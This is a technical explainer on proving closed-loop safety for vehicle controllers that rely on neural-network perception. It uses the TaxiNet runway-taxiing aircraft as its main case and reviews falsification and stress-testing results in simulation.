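# Closed-loop guarantees for controllers that rely on learned perception

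## The control loop, the learned state estimate and the TaxiNet aircraft

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands, such as a steering angle or a brake pressure. Control engineers can often prove that a controller keeps a car in its lane or an aircraft on its runway, provided the controller has the vehicle's correct position. Many newer systems use a neural network to estimate that position from camera or lidar data. Training sets the network's parameters, often millions of them, but does not specify how wrong the network's estimates can be. A closed-loop guarantee for such a system is a justified statement about how the network, controller and vehicle behave together over time.

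Work on these guarantees draws on control theory and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. Researchers have tried their methods on cars, farm robots, drones and landing aircraft, but most often on an aircraft that taxis by following the centre line of a runway. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates nine groups of techniques, five of which have been tried on taxiing.

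### One cycle of the loop

A single equation describes the whole arrangement:

next state = f(x, g(h(s(x, e))))

The state x holds the physical quantities that matter for control. For taxiing, two are enough: the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centre line in degrees. The environment e is everything else that changes the image, such as light, weather and tyre marks. The sensor s turns the state and environment into an image. The perception module h, which is the network and the code around it, turns the image into an estimate of the state. The controller g turns the estimate into an action, and the dynamics f give the next state from the current state and that action. The next image depends on this new state, which closes the loop.

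*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) folds the sensor into h. Keeping the two separate is useful because they are hard to analyse for different reasons. The network's file specifies h exactly, but a large network is too big for current verification tools. Nobody has an exact formula for s, which would have to describe how light falls on tarmac. One state can also produce many images, since the same position on the runway looks different at noon and at dusk. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the camera as a map from a state to a probability distribution over images. Distance along the runway counts as part of the environment here, because it changes what the camera records but is not one of the two numbers in the state.

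The dynamics and controller can be very simple. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use three formulas, in which p is the cross-track error, θ the heading error, φ the steering angle, v the taxi speed (5 m/s), L the distance between front and back wheels (5 m) and Δt the time step:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

new p = p + v Δt sin θ

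new θ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

The first formula is g and the other two are f. In an example with a time step of one second, the aircraft starts 2 m off the line and parallel to it, so p = 2 and θ = 0. If the network estimates this state exactly from the camera picture, the controller sets the steering to −1.48 degrees. Over the next second the aircraft rolls 5 m and its heading changes to −1.48 degrees, towards the line. In this simple model its offset is still 2 m, because the aircraft was parallel to the line when the step began. After another picture and another exact estimate, the controller sets the steering to −0.83 degrees, and over the following second the offset falls to 1.87 m and the heading reaches −2.31 degrees.

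f takes the true p and θ as inputs, while g takes only their estimates. A perception error therefore affects the aircraft only through the steering, but the steering changes the aircraft's position and so the next picture. If the network had estimated in the first cycle that the aircraft was 1 m on the wrong side of the line, the steering would have been +0.74 degrees, away from the centre.

### Reachable sets, invariants and Lyapunov functions

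Miao and colleagues define an execution of the loop as the sequence of states that the equation generates from one starting state in one environment. Their definition of safety uses a set of starting states, a set of environments and a set of unsafe states, for example all those more than 8 m from the line. The system is safe if no execution from any of those starts, in any of those environments, contains an unsafe state. The definition holds e constant during a run, which is more realistic for weather than for marks on the tarmac. Katz and colleagues let the image vary from step to step.

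The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. For an aircraft that begins within 1 m of the line, it contains every combination of offset and heading the aircraft could later have. The system is safe if its reachable set does not overlap the unsafe set.

Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed, so analysts use an over-approximation, a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. Katz and colleagues divide the plane of offsets and headings into small rectangular cells, find the range of possible steering angles in each cell, and let the aircraft move to every cell that any angle in that range could lead to. The aircraft in this model can therefore be at one corner of a cell and steer as if it were at the opposite corner. If the model never leaves the runway, neither does the original, but if it does leave,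 the analysis is inconclusive because the original might not.

An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside it. The strip within 5 m of the centre line is not an invariant for the taxiing aircraft, because an aircraft at 4.9 m and pointing outward crosses the edge before the steering can turn it. An invariant has to exclude such states, so it must be defined over both offset and heading. Miao and colleagues use a weaker notion, the control invariant set, which requires only that in every state in the set some available action keeps the system inside, not that a particular controller issues that action.

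One way to find an invariant is through a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that decreases along every trajectory and so proves convergence to a target set. It works much as energy does for a pendulum with friction. The size of the offset will not do for taxiing, since it stayed at 2 m for the whole first step of the example. For the three formulas above, with one-second steps, small angles and correct estimates, this function will do:

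V = 0.74p² + 0.44pθ + 0.087θ²

V is zero only when the aircraft is on the line and parallel to it, and each step multiplies V by about 0.62. In the worked example, V falls from 2.96 to 1.85 and then to 1.15. The set of states with V at most 4.5 is invariant, meaning that no step leads out of it, and every state in it lies within 5 m of the line. Both properties depend on correct estimates. If the estimate places the aircraft on the wrong side of the line, the first step in the example raises V from 2.96 to 3.66.

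### TaxiNet and its versions

TaxiNet is an experimental taxiing system that Boeing developed for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. As *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes it, a forward-facing camera sits on the right wing, a neural network estimates cross-track error and heading error from each image, and a handwritten controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. Most of the published experiments use X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator that renders the camera images and simulates the aircraft's motion. X-Plane also records where the aircraft actually is, so every simulated image comes with its ground truth, the true values of the errors the network estimates. Obtaining ground truth on a real runway takes extra instruments.

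Assured Autonomy aimed to provide assurance at design time and during operation for land, air and underwater vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes its first 18 months. Teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the contractor SGT worked with Boeing to test their tools on centre-line following and obstacle avoidance, using an X-Plane rig and a small test aircraft. In the live exercise the tools detected an obscured camera feed and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Collins Aerospace, which worked with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, calls the platform for its own demonstration "Boeing Deep Taxi".

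Boeing has kept working on automated taxiing. It partnered with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to test future certification rules on a design in which a learned perception subsystem detects objects and markings, and a control subsystem works the nosewheel steering, thrust and brakes under a pilot's oversight. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reported that the project included demonstrations with a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Boeing (2025) described further Caravan tests there, with pilots aboard but largely hands-off, and said that trials on a jetliner might follow. NASA reported that the aircraft followed digital instructions to the runway without additional pilot inputs. Boeing does not use the name TaxiNet for this later work, and the published analyses of TaxiNet are not evidence about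 it.

Several taxiing systems in the research literature have roughly the same name. Boeing gave the Berkeley team a network without saying which images it was trained on, so that the team would not know its likely gaps in advance. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) analysed a network with more than two million parameters. Păsăreanu and colleagues, from NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon, the University of York and Boeing, also used a full-size colour network. *Case Study* (Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) examined an industry partner's centre-line network in isolation for patterns of neuron activity that explain correct and incorrect outputs. These patterns relate to single images or sequences of images, and do not show what the aircraft does when the control loop runs.

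The Stanford version departs furthest from Boeing's. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulated a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s at Grant County International Airport, with one image a second, and trained their own small network. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, resized the picture to 128 by 256 pixels in grayscale, divided it into 128 square boxes and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each. They then shifted the mean brightness to 0.5 to help the network cope with different lighting. The resulting image is 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers, compared with 216,000 for a colour image of 200 by 360. They hoped the smaller input would make the network more robust, and they wanted a network that verification software could check quickly. Katz and colleagues later verified the same network.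 Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, include the smaller images among the simplifications that made that verification tractable.

| Study | Image and network | Controller | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | X-Plane camera images; network from Boeing, later retrained | Handwritten, sets a steering angle | 1.5 m |
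| Asaadi and colleagues | 360 by 200 colour; about 100 layers | Proportional-integral-derivative | 2 m |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | 360 by 200 colour; 24 layers | Discrete, acts on position classes | 8 m and 35 degrees |
| Julian and colleagues | 8 by 16 grayscale; 32 hidden units with simple piecewise-linear responses | Proportional, sets the rudder | 10 m |
| Katz and colleagues | The same 8 by 16 network | Proportional, sets a steering angle | Runway edge |

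An aircraft 5 m from the centre line violates the first two limits in the table but is safe under the rest. The limits differ partly because they measure different things. Asaadi and colleagues use their 2 m limit, a performance objective that their industry partners drew from professional pilots, to judge reliable tracking, and they define safety separately as staying on the pavement. The controllers also differ. A proportional-integral-derivative controller responds to accumulated past error and the error's rate of change as well as to the current estimate, so an analyst must add that memory to the state to fit the controller into the loop equation. A percentage or proof from one row of the table therefore does not apply to another.

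### What a result can claim

Katz and colleagues aim to show that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image that a learned model of the camera can produce. Such a proof covers only the inputs it allows, so if a skid mark never appears in those images, the proof does not cover a runway that has one. Other proofs define the allowed inputs by a perception contract, which lists the estimates that the network may output in each true state.

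Păsăreanu and colleagues instead compute the probability that the aircraft ever goes more than 8 m off the line, and the probability that it ever turns more than 35 degrees. Their analysis allows for perception errors, using error rates measured on 11,108 images. The results hold only if images in operation come from the same distribution as those test images, so an error rate measured in clear weather is a poor guide to the rate in fog. Asaadi and colleagues compute the probability that the offset is below 2 m at a given moment, which can be high throughout a taxi run even when the chance of at least one violation during the run is considerable.

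Testing supports a third claim, that nobody has found a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Unlike independent random runs, a directed search that finds no failure gives no bound on the failure rate, because it may have missed the conditions that cause failures. If 4,000 independent random runs all succeeded, the failure probability would be below about 0.075 percent with 95 percent confidence, for conditions drawn in the same way as the tests.

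Finding a failure in testing is much more informative than finding none. A single simulated run that ends off the runway contradicts any proof that the aircraft stays on it, provided the proof is about the same simulated system and covers that run's starting state and images. The run need not contradict a computed failure probability, because any probability above zero allows for such runs.

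## Why a proof that assumes a known state fails with learned perception

The Lyapunov function V proves that the taxiing aircraft converges to the centre line if the controller receives the correct offset and heading. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) point out in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* that safety proofs for other vehicles often rely on the same assumption. The assumption is easy to satisfy in a simulator, because the program that moves the vehicle also holds its true state and can pass it to the controller.

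Miao and colleagues compared controllers given the true state with the same controllers given learned perception in the CARLA driving simulator. They ran three controllers for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control on three tracks in six weather settings, for a total of 54 scenarios. When the simulator supplied the true state, all 54 runs were safe. When two neural networks estimated the lane position and the distance to the car ahead, only 9 runs were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The car and roads were the same in both cases. The team chose harsh weather for five of the six settings, so the failure rate here is not an estimate of how often such a car would fail in everyday use.

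### Where the proof stops applying

To prove that a set R is invariant, an engineer shows that f(x, g(x)) lies in R for every state x in R. If the network outputs an estimate x̂ that differs from x, the next state is f(x, g(x̂)) instead. The proof shows that the action g(x) is safe at x, but not that the action g(x̂) is safe at x, even if x̂ also lies in R.

For example, the proof shows that the set of states with V at most 4.5 is invariant if the controller knows the true state. Suppose the aircraft is 2.2 m to one side of the line and parallel to it, but the network estimates that it is 2.2 m to the other side. V is 3.58 in both states, so both are in the set. The controller sets the steering to +1.63 degrees, which would be correct if the estimate were accurate. Over the next second, this raises V to 5.39, so the aircraft leaves the set.

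To repair the proof, an engineer would also have to assume that in every state the system can reach, every image the camera can record leads to an estimate that keeps the system in R. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) prove the theorem with and without this assumption. They need only an invariant and a model that allows every behaviour of the real surroundings when perception is perfect, but with a neural network they must also assume that its estimates always satisfy a perception contract. They argue that nobody can prove this assumption formally, because there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which ground truth.

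Even for the tiny taxiing images, which have 8 by 16 pixels and 256 grey levels, there are about 10^308 possible pictures. Almost none of them look like a runway, and Katz and colleagues note that specifying the plausible inputs would mean defining, in pixel values, all those that do. Their learned model of the camera instead gives the proof a definite set of images. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) build a more faithful model of this kind in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, but acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates it to the real camera.

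Proofs of local robustness do not provide the missing premise either. Such a proof shows that the network's output changes little when every pixel of a given image changes by at most a small amount. The output for the original image may still be wrong, and a skid mark or a low sun changes many pixels by a large amount. Tests on recorded images can support the premise, but *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) warns that a new environment can invalidate it.

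### The separation principle

Control engineers have long designed the estimator and the controller separately, and for one class of systems a theorem justifies the practice. In this class the next state and the measurement y are linear functions of the current state x and the action u, plus random disturbances w and v:

next x = Ax + Bu + w

y = Cx + v

An estimator such as a Kalman filter uses A and B to predict the next state, then corrects the prediction by a gain L times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The controller applies u = −Kx̂, treating the estimate x̂ as if it were the true state, a practice known as certainty equivalence. Writing e for the estimation error x − x̂ gives

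next e = (A − LC)e + w − Lv

next x = (A − BK)x + BKe + w

Neither x nor u appears in the equation for e, so the estimation error follows the same course whatever the vehicle does. An engineer can therefore choose L to make the error settle without considering the controller. If K also stabilises the vehicle when the state is known, the whole loop is stable. This is the separation principle, and for costs that are quadratic in the state and action, it also means that combining the best estimator with the best controller gives the best overall design.

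*The modularity of action and perception revisited* (2018) lists what the classical separation principle assumes besides linearity: Gaussian noise in the dynamics and measurements, known covariances for both, and an estimator with an accurate copy of the commands. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) extends the result to a wider class of noise, still for linear systems. A more general version, in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), requires the controller to receive the probability distribution of the state given everything observed so far. A taxiing network that outputs two numbers per image does not provide that distribution.

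The main obstacles to using the theorem are the camera and the network, since the aircraft's taxiing formulas are almost linear at small angles. An engineer could treat the network's output as the measurement y and pass it through a Kalman filter; v would then be the network's error. The standard filter assumes that v averages zero, does not depend on the state and is uncorrelated between frames. A learned network's error can violate all three conditions, and a filter cannot remove a bias present in every measurement unless another sensor or model reveals it.

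Separation also tends to fail when the dynamics are nonlinear. Engelsman and Klein (2026), in *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence*, show that the estimation error then directly changes the vehicle's trajectory, most strongly in aggressive manoeuvres. Their control law compensates for this effect, and in simulated quadrotor flights at up to 57.6 km/h it improved stability margins by up to 55 percent over the conventional design.

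A different failure occurs when actions affect how much the sensor reveals. In an example in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026), one input is penalized but has no effect on the state, so a controller designed by separation has no reason to use it, and the system never obtains any information about the state. Cameras are similar because a vehicle can get a better view by moving. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) abandons separation for this reason and lets the controller steer toward positions where the images are more informative.

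Some nonlinear systems do have a separation principle. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) proves one under conditions that make different trajectories of the controlled vehicle converge towards each other, and likewise those of the estimator. Checking the estimator's condition for a network that works from camera images would again require a description of the camera. Even where separation holds in full, it concerns stability and average cost, and does not by itself guarantee that an aircraft stays within 1.5 m of a line.

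### Errors that persist from frame to frame

In the CARLA experiment, all nine runs in clear weather were safe, but every controller failed on every track in each of the five settings with fog and rain. The weather stayed the same throughout a run, so any effect it had on the images lasted the whole run.

The taxiing law shows what a persistent error does. Suppose the network always adds b metres to the offset and c degrees to the heading. The controller then sets

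φ = −0.74(p + b) − 0.44(θ + c)

The aircraft settles when it is parallel to the line and the steering is zero. Setting θ and φ to zero gives

p = −b − 0.59c

A position bias of 1 m therefore moves the aircraft 1 m off the line, and a heading bias of 1 degree moves it about 0.59 m. These offsets can cancel or add up. Biases of +1 m and +1 degree together put the aircraft about 1.59 m off.

In one example, an aircraft starts exactly on the line and the network's heading estimate has a constant bias of 2.6 degrees. The network first estimates that the nose points 2.6 degrees to one side, so the controller steers to the other. With one-second steps, the aircraft is 0.62 m off the line after 5 seconds and 1.30 m after 10, and it passes 1.5 m after 14. It settles at 1.55 m, where the correction for the real offset cancels the correction for the imaginary heading error. Fremont and colleagues used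 a limit of 1.5 m for a different TaxiNet controller. Under that limit, any constant heading bias above about 2.5 degrees would make this controller fail.

If the error is still 2.6 degrees in every frame but its sign is random, the typical (root-mean-square) offset is only about 0.46 m. Each error affects the aircraft's position for the next ten seconds or so, and errors of opposite sign largely cancel over that time. Roughly a dozen errors in a row would have to share the same sign to push the aircraft past 1.5 m.

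Under a constant bias, the loop remains stable but converges to the wrong line. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) therefore analyses steady-state accuracy as well as stability. A controller that also responds to the accumulated estimated offset can cancel the effect of a heading bias, but it still drives the estimated offset to zero, which leaves the true offset at −b.

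An analysis of the loop can also miss the effect of errors that persist. Akinwande and colleagues let the conditions vary freely from step to step, so their proofs cover every sequence, including those in which a condition never changes. A probability calculation that draws a new error at every step would give the aircraft a typical offset of 0.46 m and miss the case of 1.55 m. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly avoids this problem by giving each environment condition, such as a type of weather, its own distribution of estimates. Its analysis would still omit a lasting cause that is not among the listed conditions, such as dirt on the lens.

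### Errors that depend on the state

A network's error usually varies with the vehicle's position, because the view does. This can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose the taxiing network has a heading bias of 1.1 degrees on the centre line, and the bias grows by 1 degree for every metre the aircraft is from the line. A constant bias of 1.1 degrees would move the aircraft by 0.65 m. With the growing bias, the aircraft moves off the line, which increases the bias and moves the aircraft further, until it settles at 1.61 m with a bias of 2.7 degrees. If the bias grew by more than about 1.7 degrees per metre, the aircraft would not settle. Tests on images taken from the centre line would measure an error of 1.1 degrees in all of these cases.

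How much error a system can tolerate also varies with its state. Astorga and colleagues point out that a car in the middle of its lane and parallel to the road can tolerate more error than a car at the edge or at an angle.

Feedback makes the problem worse when it takes the vehicle into states that are rare in the training data. Recordings of competent driving consist mostly of images from near the middle of the lane, so a network trained on them has few examples of the view from the edge, where its errors would take the car. The same problem affects testing. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests, which compare outputs with recorded data, score a system in the states an expert driver visited, whereas closed-loop tests score it in the states its own actions produce.

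Developers can reduce the problem by collecting images more evenly. Katz and colleagues, for example, trained their model of the camera on 10,000 states spread uniformly over offsets of up to 11 m and headings of up to 30 degrees. Developers can also use a controller that keeps the vehicle near the states covered by the training data.

### Invariants with no slack

Sometimes learned perception breaks the proof while the vehicle remains safe. Astorga and colleagues describe a lane-keeping car whose safety proof used the rule that the car must always move closer to the centre line. A controller that knows the car's position can easily satisfy this rule, but one that uses a network's estimate of the position fails near the centre. If the car is 2 cm to the right and the estimate is off by 5 cm, the estimate can place the car 3 cm to the left. The controller then steers right, away from the centre,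 and breaks the rule, although the car is far from the edge of the lane.

A more accurate network does not solve this, because with any error above zero, the estimate can still fall on the wrong side of the centre when the car is close enough to it. The rule is therefore relaxed to apply only when the car is far enough from the centre.

A rule that V must fall at every step also tolerates no error, because V is zero when the aircraft is on the line and parallel to it, and any steering then makes V rise. The weaker claim that V never exceeds 4.5 tolerates some error, because a correct step from V = 4.5 brings V down to about 2.8.

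### Accuracy per image and safety of the loop

Developers usually compare perception networks by their average accuracy on labelled images. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, tested whether this accuracy predicts how well a car keeps to its lane. They used four lane detectors to steer a simulated car through 100 one-second clips from real drives, with the controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. As the car departed from the recorded path, they warped the recorded frames to show what its camera would have seen. They then repeated the runs with a patch on the road designed to mislead the detector. In the table, accuracy is the share of lane-line points that a detector placed within 20 pixels of the truth, and deviation is the car's largest distance from the lane centre.

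| Detector | Accuracy, normal road | Deviation, normal road | Accuracy, with patch | Deviation, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |

On normal roads, PolyLaneNet was by far the least accurate detector, but the car kept to its lane about as well with it as with the others. With the patch, PolyLaneNet was less accurate than SCNN, but the car deviated least when using it. This is partly because lines drawn some way off but parallel to the real ones still guide the car along the lane, and because points near the car matter more for steering than distant ones. However, the runs lasted only one second, and a persistent bias might have led to larger differences in deviation between the detectors over a longer run. The paper also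 reports correlations between accuracy and deviation, but it doesn't make clear whether a high value of the deviation measure is good or bad, so the raw figures are safer evidence.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for seven planners, which output a path for the car rather than an estimate of its state. It compares the average distance between the planned and recorded paths with a driving score from closed-loop simulation. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a better score. With only seven planners, this correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.43), but a moderate relation is still possible. UniAD had the smallest path error, 0.73, but the second-worst driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 and the best score, 65.9.

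A better open-loop score, which also accounts for collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight planners. The rankings still differed in places. SafeDrive came third on the open-loop score but fifth in closed loop, where it was penalised for driving too slowly out of caution, so the closed-loop score measures more than safety. Wang and colleagues suggest a "snowball effect", in which small deviations compound, as one possible reason for the remaining gap, but they did not isolate it. They also cite work by a Waymo team which found a regular relationship between open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rates within one family of networks, but not across different architectures. Accuracy may be a reasonable guide when a developer compares versions of one design.

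A more accurate network can also be harder to verify. For a simulated emergency-braking system, Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks that estimate the distance to an obstacle. With the most accurate network, which had an average error of 0.17 m, they proved the system safe in 10 small regions of the state space in about ten hours on one graphics processor. With a simpler network whose average error was 0.38 m, they proved it safe in 120 regions in the same time.

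An average error does not show how errors are distributed over time and states. Suppose two taxiing networks make errors only in heading. Network A has errors of 1 degree with random sign in clear weather and a constant bias of 2.6 degrees in fog, which affects one run in ten. Network B has errors of 2.6 degrees with random sign in all weather. A's average error is 1.16 degrees, less than half of B's. Yet under the taxiing law, A takes the aircraft more than 1.5 m off the line in every foggy run that lasts 15 seconds, which is 10 percent of all runs. With B, the chance of this in a one-minute run is at most about 1 percent.

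*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes judging each perception error by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision, as well as by how often the error occurs. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) bounds how much performance a controller loses by treating learned estimates as true. The bound depends on how sensitive the control loop is to measurement noise and on the largest error anywhere in the region where the system operates, rather than on the average error.

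## Searching a simulator for failures of the whole loop

Accuracy on single images does not reliably predict how a vehicle will behave, so engineers usually start by running the whole loop in a simulator and looking for runs that fail. Falsification automates this search. It needs a simulator that can render images and model the vehicle's motion, and a requirement that a program can check, but it works without a formula for the camera or access to the network's parameters.

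### From a requirement to a score

The engineer first lists the scenario parameters, which are the conditions that may vary between runs, such as the starting position or the time of day. Each parameter gets a range. A program picks a value for each one, the simulator runs the loop, and the program scores the run by how far it was from violating the requirement. With only a pass or fail, an aircraft that nearly left the permitted strip would get the same result as one that never strayed, and the program would have no basis for choosing which values to try next.

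Boeing required TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line, so a suitable score for a simulated run is 1.5 minus the largest offset in metres. A run in which the aircraft strays 1.2 m scores 0.3, and one in which it strays 4 m scores −2.5. A negative score means a violation. Researchers call this score the robustness of the run, which is different from the local robustness of a network.

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes falsification as a global optimisation problem and lists several ways to solve it, including genetic algorithms, reinforcement learning, surrogate models and cross-entropy optimisation. A surrogate model is a fast approximation, fitted to the scores so far, that predicts the scores of untried runs. Cross-entropy optimisation draws a batch of runs, keeps the worst, and shifts the sampling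 towards parameter values like theirs. Purely random sampling does not use the scores, so it finds rare failures more slowly, but the share of its runs that fail is a fair estimate of the failure rate for the chosen mix of conditions.

### VerifAI and Scenic on TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates and scores simulated runs, and Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios with random elements. They varied six parameters:

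- distance along the runway, up to 2,000 m
- starting offset, up to 8 m to either side
- starting heading, up to 30 degrees off the centre line
- cloud type, from six options between clear and stormy
- rain, absent in two thirds of runs and otherwise between 25 and 100 percent
- time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm

The rain setting started at 25 percent because X-Plane did not seem to draw any rain below about that level. The team also varied a tyre mark on the runway at first, but removed it after finding it had almost no effect.

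Each run lasted 30 seconds. An aircraft that starts 8 m off the line violates the 1.5 m requirement immediately, so the team relaxed the requirement to let the aircraft take up to 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m, after which it had to stay there. The score for this version is 1.5 minus the largest offset from the tenth second onwards. The team chose the starting ranges so that the aircraft could always recover within 10 seconds.

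Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement only 55.2 percent of the time, and in 9.1 percent of runs the aircraft left the runway altogether. Plotting the scores against each parameter revealed three problems:

- **Dim light.** TaxiNet consistently failed to track the line in the early morning but did well in the late morning.
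- **A runway intersection.** Another runway crosses the test runway at about 1,450 m and interrupts its markings. Aircraft that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m typically scored around −30, which means they ended up more than 30 m from the line.
- **The aircraft's own shadow.** Performance was poor at 2 to 3 pm under a clear sky, although the picture was bright and TaxiNet did very well at noon. The shadow enters the camera's view shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud.

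To test whether shadows caused the afternoon fluctuations, the team fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds, and varied only the time of day. They ran this series in the simulator with and without shadows. The fluctuations disappeared in the runs without shadows.

They also reran the failures with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's errors were necessary for all of these failures. A more tolerant controller might still have met the requirement despite some of the same errors.

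The team then retrained the network on new sets of simulator images, each the same size as the original training set. One set was a random sample of the full scenario. Another used a Halton sequence, which spreads samples more evenly than random draws. A third took half its images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, which includes the intersection, and gave extra weight to the first 400 m.

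| Network | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's original selection | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random sample of the scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Evenly spread sample | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | Extra weight on the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied images. Retraining on the evenly spread sample removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but did not fix the problem at the intersection. The specialised network rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed by several metres. It did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. The test runs came from the same scenario as the training images, so the figures after retraining do not show how the network would perform at another airport. Fremont and colleagues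 call the remaining 14 percent failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment.

Training further on the failures was less successful. The team continued training the generic network with 20 percent more images. When the extra images came from the general scenario, the success rate rose from 82 to 85 percent. When they came from conditions that a cross-entropy search had linked to failure, the rate stayed at 82 percent. When they all showed the intersection, it fell to 73 percent.

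The cross-entropy search itself worked well. After about 1,200 runs on the generic network, it was drawing 95 percent of its starting positions from between 1,200 and 1,600 m, and so had located the intersection without a map of the airport.

### Adaptive stress testing

In the VerifAI runs, the search set the conditions only at the start of each run. Julian and colleagues instead let the search disturb the camera image at every step. Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, which they defined as an offset of more than 10 m before the aircraft has travelled 200 m.

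The small Stanford network had done well in ordinary conditions. In 400 random simulations, 100 in each of four cloud conditions, the aircraft started up to 5 m off the line and up to 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds, it was within about 1 m of the line and 2 degrees of the right heading in every simulation.

In the search, a reinforcement learning algorithm plays a game against the controller by choosing the disturbances. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's assumed probability, so larger disturbances lower the reward. A run that ends without a failure incurs a large penalty, which grows with the distance from failure. To maximise its total reward, the algorithm therefore looks first for a failure and then for a more likely one.

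Even a 128-pixel image has far too many possible disturbances to try them all. Julian and colleagues reduced the choice at each step to a single number, δ, the most that any pixel may change on a scale from 0 to 1. For each image, a neural network verification program called Marabou found the disturbance within that limit that moved the rudder command furthest in the chosen direction. Each Marabou query tests a yes-or-no question, such as whether any permitted disturbance can raise the command by more than a given amount. The team ran ten queries at a time to narrow down the largest possible change.

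With two choices per step, full disturbance in either direction, a tree search gave these results:

| Largest pixel change | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | No failure found; offset stayed below 5 m |
| 0.027 | No failure found |
| 0.028 | Failure after 26 steps |
| 0.035 | Failure after 21 steps |
| 0.040 | Failure after 11 steps |

At 0.040, pushing the rudder command the same way at every step was enough to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.035 it was not, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, so that it crossed the centre line with enough momentum to run off the other side. The search took one to six hours with a tree search and 24 to 36 hours with deep Q-learning, but deep Q-learning learned a strategy that works from any starting state.

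The failing runs also showed that the disturbances had their greatest effect when the aircraft crossed the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes. When the team replayed the strategy from different points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed in a gap and otherwise stayed on.

The published likelihoods correspond to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the 11-step failure requires 11 consecutive disturbances of four standard deviations each. The formula depends only on the size of each disturbance, even though Marabou picks the worst pattern of that size. The likelihoods are useful for ranking failures and identifying the "most likely" one, but they do not estimate how often an aircraft would leave a real taxiway.

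### NASA and Boeing's statistical failure analysis

Researchers from NASA and Boeing analysed a system they call Autonomous Center Line Tracking, which has the same basic design as TaxiNet. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, describes their tool, SYSAI, which fits a surrogate model to the largest offset in each run. It then chooses new runs near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where another result is most informative. SYSAI produces a map of that boundary as well as a set of failures.

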